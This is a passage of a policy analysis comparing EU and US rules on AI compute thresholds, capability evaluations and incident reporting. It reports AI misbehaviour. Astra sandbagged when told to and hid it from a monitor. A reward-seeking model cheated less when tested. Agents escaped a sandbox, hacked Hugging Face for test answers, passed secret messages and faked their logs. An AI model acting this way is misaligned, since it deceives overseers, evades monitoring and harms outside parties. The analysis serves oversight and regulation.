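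Curl suggests that California's Department of Technology may need to add the teacher model's compute to the student's, but concedes that the teacher's compute would be hard to trace. Adding all of it would also classify a tiny student as a frontier model, however little the student had learned from the teacher. The department took public comments until June 2026 for its first yearly review of the law's definitions, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

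### Models that other companies modify

Other companies can train an open-weight model further. Under the Commission's test, whoever does so becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects few modifications to exceed this threshold at present. The rule applies only to outsiders, so the original developer's 2×10^25 update in the example does not create a new provider.

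If that developer publishes the weights after the update, the mark for a company that modifies the model is a third of the total, or about 3.5×10^25 operations. A company that fine-tunes the model with 4×10^25 operations becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk. It has to notify the Commission and assess the modified model's risks, although its general documentation duties cover only the modification. A company that uses 5×10^24 operations is below the mark and has none of these obligations.

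If the second company doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the 10^25 threshold, about 3.3×10^24, for models with systemic risk. The same 5×10^24 modification would then make the company a provider. A company can therefore take on a provider's obligations because the original developer kept its compute figure secret.

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have used a fixed figure instead. According to a California State Assembly analysis, fine-tuning a covered model with 3×10^25 operations or more would have created a new covered model. The Commission chose a proportion because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute.

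SB 53 has no equivalent rule, and it is unclear whether a company that modifies someone else's model must count the compute used in the original training. Curl thinks the statute seems to require it, and gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models extensively. If Airbnb fine-tuned one for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer. Alibaba has not disclosed Qwen's training compute, so neither Airbnb nor the state could easily check whether the model crosses the threshold.

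California's definition of a frontier developer supports the opposite reading, because it refers to the computing power "the person" has used or intends to use. On that reading Airbnb would not be a frontier developer, but a frontier model could exist without any frontier developer. Suppose the developer in the example publishes its weights at 8.6×10^25 operations, before the update, and another company performs the 2×10^25 update. The updated model has taken 1.06×10^26 operations to train, but neither company has used 10^26. The EU rule would not make the second company a provider either, since 2×10^25 is less than a third of 8.6×10^25, but the original developer would still have its own EU duties.

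### Who can check the figure

The EU, UK and US regimes surveyed in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rely on developers to report their own compute, and none has an independent technical way to verify it. The developer has the best records of the model's design, the amount of data and the activity of its chips. It also decides which runs count as training and which as experiments.

*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, recommends that developers report estimates from both methods. If the formula gives 3.6×10^25 but the logs show the 50,000-chip cluster running for 40 days instead of 24, the developer would need to explain the difference. There may be a good reason for it, such as a failed run that the law doesn't count. Comparing the estimates is a good way to find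 mistakes, but a dishonest developer could make them agree because it supplies both.

Erben and colleagues would also investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. But an honest developer would look just as suspicious if it had a better training method or used distillation. Outsiders also have little published information to compare with a reported figure. At the time of the study, DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had shared details of its training methods and how it divided its compute.

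A cloud provider's billing records can show the maximum compute a customer could have used for training with that provider. They don't include chips the customer owns or rents elsewhere, and they don't show which chip-hours went into the finished model. Erben and colleagues say it is unclear whether the EU has the legal authority to obtain these records.

Software can help identify training from its pattern of power and network use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but researchers have not systematically tested them against customers trying to disguise their work. Splitting a run across several providers makes classification less accurate.

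Electricity use can reveal a large cluster even if its owner doesn't disclose it. At roughly 700 watts per chip, the 50,000 chips in the example would draw about 35 megawatts, not counting cooling. A meter can't show whether the cluster is training a language model or running a climate simulation, and no published study measures how often a test based on power use would misclassify one as the other.

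Counting operations on the chip itself would be more direct. H100 chips already have performance counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and software with the right access can interfere with them. One proposal would put 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, taking up less than 1% of its area. Each block would use up an allowance of authorised computation. No working prototype of such a meter exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment.

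Even a perfect meter would count operations that the legal figure excludes. Developers often recalculate intermediate results during training to save memory. This can add about a third to the operations a chip performs, and the Commission leaves these extra operations out of the total. The meter would also count evaluations and failed experiments. Someone would still have to use the developer's records to decide which operations to subtract.

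All these checks work only on clusters or runs that the authorities already know about. To find undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues suggest keeping a database of large clusters, requiring cloud companies to identify their biggest customers, and protecting whistleblowers. A whistleblower could reveal facts that can't be learned from the hardware, such as whether managers called a run an experiment to keep it out of the total.

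### Compute used when a model runs

Running a finished model for a user, known as inference, does not change the model's weights, so it is neither training nor a modification. The EU's list of counted activities stops at deployment, and inference happens after that. The thresholds compared in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) make no provision for inference.

The 200-billion-parameter model uses about 4×10^11 operations for each token it writes. If it writes a trillion tokens a day for all its users, it will use as much compute in about nine months as its training did. Compute at run time can also take the place of training compute. Ansari gives an illustration, not an experimental result, in which an ability requires 10^26 operations of training if the model answers in a single pass, but only 10^24 if it can work longer at run time. A model trained with 10^24 operations would be below both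 the EU and the American thresholds.

Adding inference compute to the total would not solve this. Developers learn total use, like the number of users, only after release, if at all, and both are poor guides to what one attacker could do. A limit on the compute spent on each question would be more relevant, but users could divide a hard task into many smaller questions.

Some of this compute does count under the Commission's rule on synthetic data. If the developer has the model use a million tokens to solve a mathematics problem, and the purpose is to produce unpublished training data for its next model, those 4×10^17 operations count towards the next model's total. They would not count towards any model's total if the model solved the same problem for a customer.

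## Setting a capability threshold and deciding when a model has crossed it

A developer can calculate a model's training compute from its own records, but finding out what the model can do requires testing. Before that, someone has to decide which ability matters and how much of it is too much. Companies have done most of this work so far, in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a detailed recent example, published with the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cyber capability, one level above "High".

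### From a route to harm to a written threshold

The first step is to describe how people could be harmed. OpenAI's scenarios include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each scenario, OpenAI assesses whether the model would reduce the skill, time, money or effort an attacker needs. It also considers attacks in which the model breaks into a system without being asked.

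The developer then looks for the ability that most attackers lack. In these scenarios, that is mainly finding a zero-day (a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about) and writing an exploit (a program that uses the flaw to take control). Few people can do this against well-defended software.

Under OpenAI's threshold, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The second is that, given only a general goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish. A model that needs an expert's guidance at each step meets neither condition. The threshold doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or which defences make a system "hardened".

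A threshold may also need a baseline. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if a well-funded team could use it for work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. "Otherwise" here means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, the threshold would become harder to cross as capable models spread, because each new model would add little to what attackers already had.

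### Choosing tests and bringing out the model's best performance

Testing OpenAI's threshold directly would mean attacking critical systems, so evaluators use substitutes. One of OpenAI's substitutes is ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, and has to build an exploit. The grader checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any command the attacker chooses. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

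OpenAI suspects that this score is inflated because Astra's training data may have included many of these flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was working on, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days in the process.

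The table gives results from four other tests. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, ran the last two.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit software similar to that in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
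| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attacks with many steps | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The SRE-Bench figures count a task as solved if the model succeeds in any of four attempts, and the CyScenarioBench figures also count a task as solved after a single success. Astra's average success rate on CyScenarioBench was 59%. Counting any success is a better guide than the average to what a patient attacker could do, because an attacker can usually try again.

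A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. In OpenAI's most thorough trial, Astra had web access, its highest reasoning setting and up to 64 subagents, and was told to break into a widely used browser. Security experts supervised but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this build lacked some of the browser's usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. The testers would have recorded a failure if they had stopped the trial after a day. In a separate trial, Astra took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

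Safety training also lowers scores, because the model refuses dangerous questions that it could answer. Evaluators can test a "helpful-only" version without this training, or they can adjust the score. On a 60-question test of practical knowledge about biological weapons, Astra scored 63% when refusals earned no credit and 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. The pass mark was 80%, so the result depended on how OpenAI treated refusals. Counting them all as correct overstates the model's knowledge, but overstating it is safer than understating it when the purpose is to rule out a danger.

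### Adding a margin and deciding

Models can improve after testing, and tests can miss abilities, so a developer that waits for proof that a model has crossed a threshold may act too late. Anthropic's original policy required a sixfold buffer, measured by the scale of training, between the models it tested and the danger level. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its log of policy changes that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer. It dropped the requirement in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was not yet advanced enough to determine how large a buffer should be.

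OpenAI's pass marks leave some margin for safety because they trigger caution before anyone has shown that the model could cause a disaster. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, recruited 36 experts to take a virology test, and they averaged 22%. OpenAI set the pass mark at 31%, near the 80th percentile of the experts' scores, and Astra scored 56%. For newer tests of whether a model could help design novel pathogens, OpenAI set pass marks using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it calls them preliminary. It gives no pass marks for the cyber tests.

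OpenAI started to act before it was sure that Astra had reached the Critical level. In August 2026 it announced that it "cannot rule out" that level. It strengthened its safeguards, delayed parts of the model's development and release, and on 1 September declared that Astra met the threshold.

That decision required judgement. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. OpenAI's own experts saw it break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, but two systems are too few to count as "many". Given this doubt, OpenAI took the cautious option and treated the threshold as crossed. A regulator would have a harder time if it had to prove the same point over a developer's objections.

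### Who sets the threshold

| | Who writes the threshold | Who chooses the tests | Who decides that a model crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Executive Order 14409 | The National Security Agency (NSA), with other agencies | The same agencies, in secret | The director of the NSA |
| Secure AI Act (bill in Congress) | Congress, in general terms | A board based at a standards agency | Unclear; the bill has no process for disputes |

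California's SB 53 requires large developers to write their own thresholds and adhere to them. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, works in a similar way. Developers know their own models best and can replace a test as soon as it stops working, but they also have a commercial interest in the result.

The thresholds that attract public attention may lack legal force. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary and uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense rather than a statutory one. The company has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and the EU Code, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. A model could therefore cross a threshold in one document without crossing one in the other.

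Under Executive Order 14409, the government sets the threshold and decides which models have crossed it. The order gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to develop a classified process for measuring cyber capability and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached that level after consulting other officials. Developers can ask about a model while it is still in development, and agencies share their assessments with them "as appropriate". The government uses the designation to determine which models it asks to see early.

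In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists objected that the NSA's double role leaves no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposed using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors, while leaving the final decision to agencies with security clearance. The centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. They are less independent of the NSA than of the companies, because the Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs, would designate the assessors. The centres also have existing ties to the agencies, which the Federation counts as an advantage.

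The NSA could publish its threshold while keeping its test tasks secret, much as OpenAI published the wording of its Critical level but kept its most sensitive test material private. There are good reasons to hide the tasks, but they do not apply to the threshold. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model to pass or fail them, and Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is hard to interpret because the flaws were public. Some tasks are also dangerous to publish. All but one of the flaws in OpenAI's Sandbox Bench were zero-days, and OpenAI is withholding the details until the software's makers can fix them.

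Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would define the models it covers by their capabilities. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the bill covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that pose serious risks to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop the tests and review them periodically. The NSA would get access to a covered model at least 21 days before release, and a developer that refused would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

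The bill partly addresses the federation's objection by giving the tests to one body and access to another. It also avoids a licensing system, since the developer would not need approval to release the model or have to fix what the NSA found. The phrase "could be modified" is sensible in principle, because anyone who obtains a model's weights can remove its safeguards or train it further, but it would make developers responsible for abilities that their own tests did not reveal. King & Spalding considers the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends.

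### How reliable the measurements are

Capability tests quickly become too easy to be useful. OpenAI retired two of its older hacking tests with Astra because they were saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum to be compared. SRE-Bench was new to OpenAI's system cards, but Astra scored 99.2% on it, so it can show almost no improvement in the next model.

A saturated test can still show that a model has an ability, but developers don't always accept the result. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on running automated influence campaigns, a helpful-only version scored within the range for the second tier of its harmful manipulation threshold. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the campaigns targeted simulated people. Both criticisms are fair, but they would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made them before the model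 scored in that range.

When tests can no longer show whether a model has crossed a threshold, developers rely on subjective judgment. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that this judgment relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, rated the risk from automated research as very low.

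METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report and agreed with the rating, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR based its agreement partly on its own later tests and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR also questioned Anthropic's use of a survey, since its own research had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to similar questions. METR noted that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

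Anthropic has since used a harder test called CoBench, in which a model must diagnose problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi's account of the company's August 2026 report, gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an internal model called Model 2. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%, but no model has come close enough to show whether that figure is right. Mythos 5's lower score is odd because Anthropic had removed the tasks that Mythos Preview solved reliably, which should have put Mythos Preview at a disadvantage.

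Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Better elicitation does not remove the problem, and OpenAI describes all its 2026 results as a lower bound on what Astra can do. On a test of predicting which proteins bind to a target, Astra scored 0%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. Refusals can't explain the drop, because a helpful-only model also scored 0%. OpenAI also found that some interim versions of the model had learned from a variable name in the software how many correct answers each question had, and it is retiring the test.

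A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do this on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. If the threshold had been 80%, sandbagging would have brought the model below it. OpenAI also told Astra to hide what it was doing, and a second AI model that read Astra's written reasoning then caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra. The experiment shows that Astra can sandbag, but since it was following instructions, the result is not evidence that it does so of its own accord.

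Some models behave differently when they know they are being tested. In an experiment described in Anthropic's August report, researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means. According to thezvi, it cheated often on impossible programming tasks, but significantly less when the researchers presented the task as a test for cheating. The version without this training showed no significant change. An evaluator who used only the openly labelled test would have underestimated how often the trained model cheated.

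A reliable test is of no use if the policy sets no threshold for the danger it measures. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although cyber incidents drove many of the changes in Anthropic's report. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, which had internet access and lacked their normal safeguards. Models acted against real targets in ten runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Largely because of this, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", though it thought its formal arguments probably still supported the lower rating.

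### Rewording thresholds as models approach them

Anthropic built its policy on what it calls if-then commitments, which require the company to have stronger safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of capability. The purpose is to settle the condition before the company has a valuable product waiting for release. But Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated research twice and its threshold for novel weapons once since rewriting the whole policy in February 2026.

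The research threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example of the second condition, developers triple their compute in a year and get three times as much out of each unit, a ninefold gain. At double that pace, they would make two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

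In July, Anthropic clarified that an acceleration offset by a slowdown elsewhere would not count. Suppose that progress would have slowed to a threefold gain a year without AI tools, and that the tools keep it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace, since two years of threefold gains would also produce a ninefold gain, but the threshold is not met. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, not a steady trend. This position is coherent, but it makes the threshold harder to cross at a time when, by thezvi's reading of the August report, Anthropic believes that AI is already speeding up its work by somewhat less than double.

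Anthropic's revision of 26 May made the weapons threshold easier to meet in one way and harder in another. In February, Anthropic had described the threat as moderately resourced groups making novel weapons with the potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The May version lowers the bar to harm comparable with that of COVID-19 or worse, but it counts only models that can stand in for scarce experts, which leaves out other ways a model might help. In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which it called the most capable model it had trained. In September, it judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the revised threshold, "with some uncertainty". The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that Mythos 5 prompted the change.

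thezvi expects any leading developer whose model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless to change the threshold or find some other way around it. He also expects developers to act if a model is plainly dangerous but technically below the line, and thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far. His objection is that a commitment is worth little unless the company honours it when doing so seems unnecessary. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, but that is a decision about one model and doesn't bind the company next time.

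OpenAI kept the same two conditions from its August warning about Astra to its September decision, and accepted a delay. It had less need to rewrite them because words such as "many" and "hardened" can be interpreted in many ways.

SB 53 allows a developer to amend its framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change. Anyone can then compare the old and new wording, as they already can with Anthropic's voluntary policy, which has a public changelog. If the NSA changed its classified threshold, the public would have no way of knowing.

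## What developers must report, to whom and how fast

A developer above a threshold must disclose information before training a model, when releasing it, while using it internally, and after something goes wrong. Some of this information goes to officials and some to the public. Deadlines range from 24 hours to three months.

### Before and during training

The revoked Executive Order 14110 created the broadest American reporting duty at this stage. Section 4.2 required developers to tell the federal government what training they were doing or planning, who held the model's weights, and how they protected both. They also had to report red-teaming results. Until the government's standards agency issued guidance on such tests, this meant the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on influencing real or virtual events, and on whether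 the model could copy or spread itself.

The order required these reports "on an ongoing basis" but set no schedule. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports, due by 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. A company would have to notify the bureau if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a very large computing cluster, or if it planned to do either within six months. The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. Under this schedule, a company planning to start training in February 2025 would have had to give notice by 15 October 2024.

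The proposed questions covered the order's subjects and anything else related to the model's safety and reliability or national security. Because officials would have written the questions after each notice, they could have asked about a new danger without changing the rule. The department never finalized the rule.

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, which is in force, requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the compute threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Developers usually know that a model will meet the threshold before it does. The 50,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would pass 10^25 operations after about a week, but its owner would have known the size of the run long before. If the company settled its plans two months before training, the notice would be due about six weeks before training began. The Act also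 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, though it can withhold trade secrets.

No American law now in force requires a developer to tell the government that it is training a model. The state laws require more when the developer releases the model.

### At release

SB 53, in the text hosted by the law firm Sidley, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it tests models against them, which safeguards it applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. Other required subjects include outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, incident response, internal governance, and the risk that a model used internally will get around the developer's oversight. The developer must review the framework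 every year and publish any material change within 30 days.

A company could cover each subject on this list in a vague paragraph. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, includes the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. The FRONTIER Act bill would give a new Commerce Department official 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks by regulation, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

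Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. It must give the company's website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. A system card containing all this meets the requirement, so companies that already publish detailed cards have little to add. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have largely the same requirements, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

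SB 53 lets developers redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. They don't have to send the full version to the state, so California officials see the same redacted framework as the public.

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice send the Commission's AI Office an unredacted framework within five business days of adopting it, and a report on each model by the time they release it. This lets a company show the regulator its defences without revealing them to attackers.

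### During internal use

A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, often with fewer safeguards than customers will get. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months by default, or on another "reasonable schedule" if they inform the office in writing. Cal OES offers a confidential channel for the summaries on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

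The office has to restrict these documents to staff with a specific need to read them. It receives only summaries of the assessments, and the statute sets no minimum standard for an assessment. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that a reporting duty of this kind can encourage companies to assess less, or less rigorously, because a company that looks for problems has more to report.

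### What counts as an incident

The three state laws define a critical safety incident identically. They differ mainly in how long a developer has to report one.

| Regime | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Access to or theft of weights, or loss of control, that kills or injures someone; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Cal OES; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police | Exempt from the public records law; Cal OES publishes anonymised yearly information |
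| RAISE Act (New York) | Same as California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Confidential filing |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same as California | 72 hours | A state agency | Confidential filing |
| EU Code of Practice | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The AI Act's confidentiality rules bind officials |
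| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Access to or theft of weights; loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception, as in the state laws | None in the sponsors' summary; 15 days or 24 hours in their earlier discussion draft | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; state attorneys general can opt in | Sponsors' summary gives no rule for incident reports |

The injury requirement in the state laws can delay reports until they can do little to prevent harm. If spies copied the weights of the most capable model in California, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until someone was hurt. Under the FRONTIER Act, the theft itself would be reportable, and signatories of the EU Code would have five days to report it.

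SB 53's incident section, as published by the legal research site Counsel Stack, requires only four things in a report to the state: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. A developer that later learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office must review only developers' reports.

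The EU Code requires much more. Signatories must describe the chain of events, the harm, their response and, as they learn more, the root cause. They must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then file a final report within 60 days.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an isolated environment. AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model escaped, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the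 agents were its own.

The exact day OpenAI made the connection matters because most of the deadlines depend on when the developer knew. If it did so on 21 July, the latest possible date, a report would have been due by 5 August under SB 53, the only one of the three state laws then in force.

California officials decided that OpenAI owed no report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office said lawmakers did not intend SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI company.

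KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* oversimplifies the reason for this. It says the law covers only deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the law also has a deception category, which requires no injury, and the exclusion applies only to evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, not an attack on another company.

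In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the models had arguably deceived OpenAI, as the deception category requires, by bypassing its restrictions and trying to pass its test with stolen answers. But nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The category also requires a materially higher catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena thought would be the hardest element to establish because the break-in injured no one and did limited financial damage.

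The evidence of deception became stronger after the state had given its view. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that OpenAI had permitted. According to Mission Local's account of it, the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. Faking logs is a clear example of deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. The question of catastrophic risk is less clear-cut, but SB 53's definition of such a risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The break-in was an attack of that kind on a much smaller scale, and a cautious developer would have reported it.

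If OpenAI had filed an incident report, the public would have learned nothing from it directly, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the public records law. The state would have received the four required items, but Arnold and Llerena list questions these would leave open, such as how secure the test environment was, how long OpenAI took to notice the escape, and whether it had seen earlier warning signs. The outside investigation didn't answer all of these questions either. METR and Redwood Research agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded, and OpenAI limited them to an 18-day period ending on 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May.

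In the EU, the duties on developers applied in July, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August. The Act requires a report "without undue delay". OpenAI has also signed the Code, whose five-day limit for reporting cybersecurity breaches would have expired by 26 July. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act required a report. It defines a serious incident mainly by its consequences, such as death or serious harm to property, and generally exempts the testing of models before their release. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the duty applied. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

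A Commission spokesperson quoted in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a separate incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office has asked for more information about the Hugging Face break-in and about an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the Office found the documents that the companies had volunteered insufficient.

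None of the other regimes was in force at the time of the incident. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027. Had they been in force, either would have required a report by 24 July if the incident met the definition they share with California's law. Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's announcement. Its definition fits the break-in better because it covers loss of control even if nobody is hurt. The 15-day deadline in the earlier draft would have fallen on 5 August. Executive Order 14110 had no separate duty to report incidents. Under the 2024 proposed rule, OpenAI could have waited until the notice due on 15 October and then taken another 30 days to answer the bureau's questions.

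### Near misses and deadlines

Under the state definition, developers must decide whether an event shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe before they report it. Arnold and Llerena object that this reverses the purpose of reporting, since officials often need the report to judge the risk. They would broaden the definition to include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced biological or cyber ability, and security failures, and would keep the narrow definition for more burdensome disclosures. In August, OpenAI also asked the state to strengthen SB 53, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

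*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents as events that "did or could have caused harm", which includes near misses. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Rep. Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to report near misses in which only luck, or someone other than the developer, prevented a serious incident. For example, a developer would have to report that its model had nearly disabled a power station if the attack failed only because the station was offline. If the developer's own safeguards had stopped the attack, the near-miss rule would not apply, although the attempt itself might still be reportable.

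Moran's bill also covers attempts to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access, and its exception for evaluations is narrower than California's. Behaviour in a test is exempt only if the test alone elicited it, the model is not in production, and the behaviour doesn't indicate what the model would do in production. The Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly be reportable. Developers would also have to report dangerous abilities, such as speeding up attacks on critical infrastructure, even if no one had used them yet.

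The drawback of a wide definition is the number of reports it produces. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the break-in and similar incidents. The complaint alleges that company officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). An office with a small technical staff could read 80 short reports from one developer, but fully investigating all of them would be much harder. Ziosi lists how to triage incident information as another choice for California.

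Officials need to hear about an incident early enough to warn others, but engineers need time to find out what happened. The better designs therefore require an early first report and let developers add details later. Moran's bill requires a first report within seven days of when the developer knows or reasonably believes that a reportable event has happened, faster reports if there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and supplements as more facts emerge. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest a simple notice where a full report would get in the way of stopping the damage. California's 15-day deadline is long for a report of four items that a developer could write down in a few hours.

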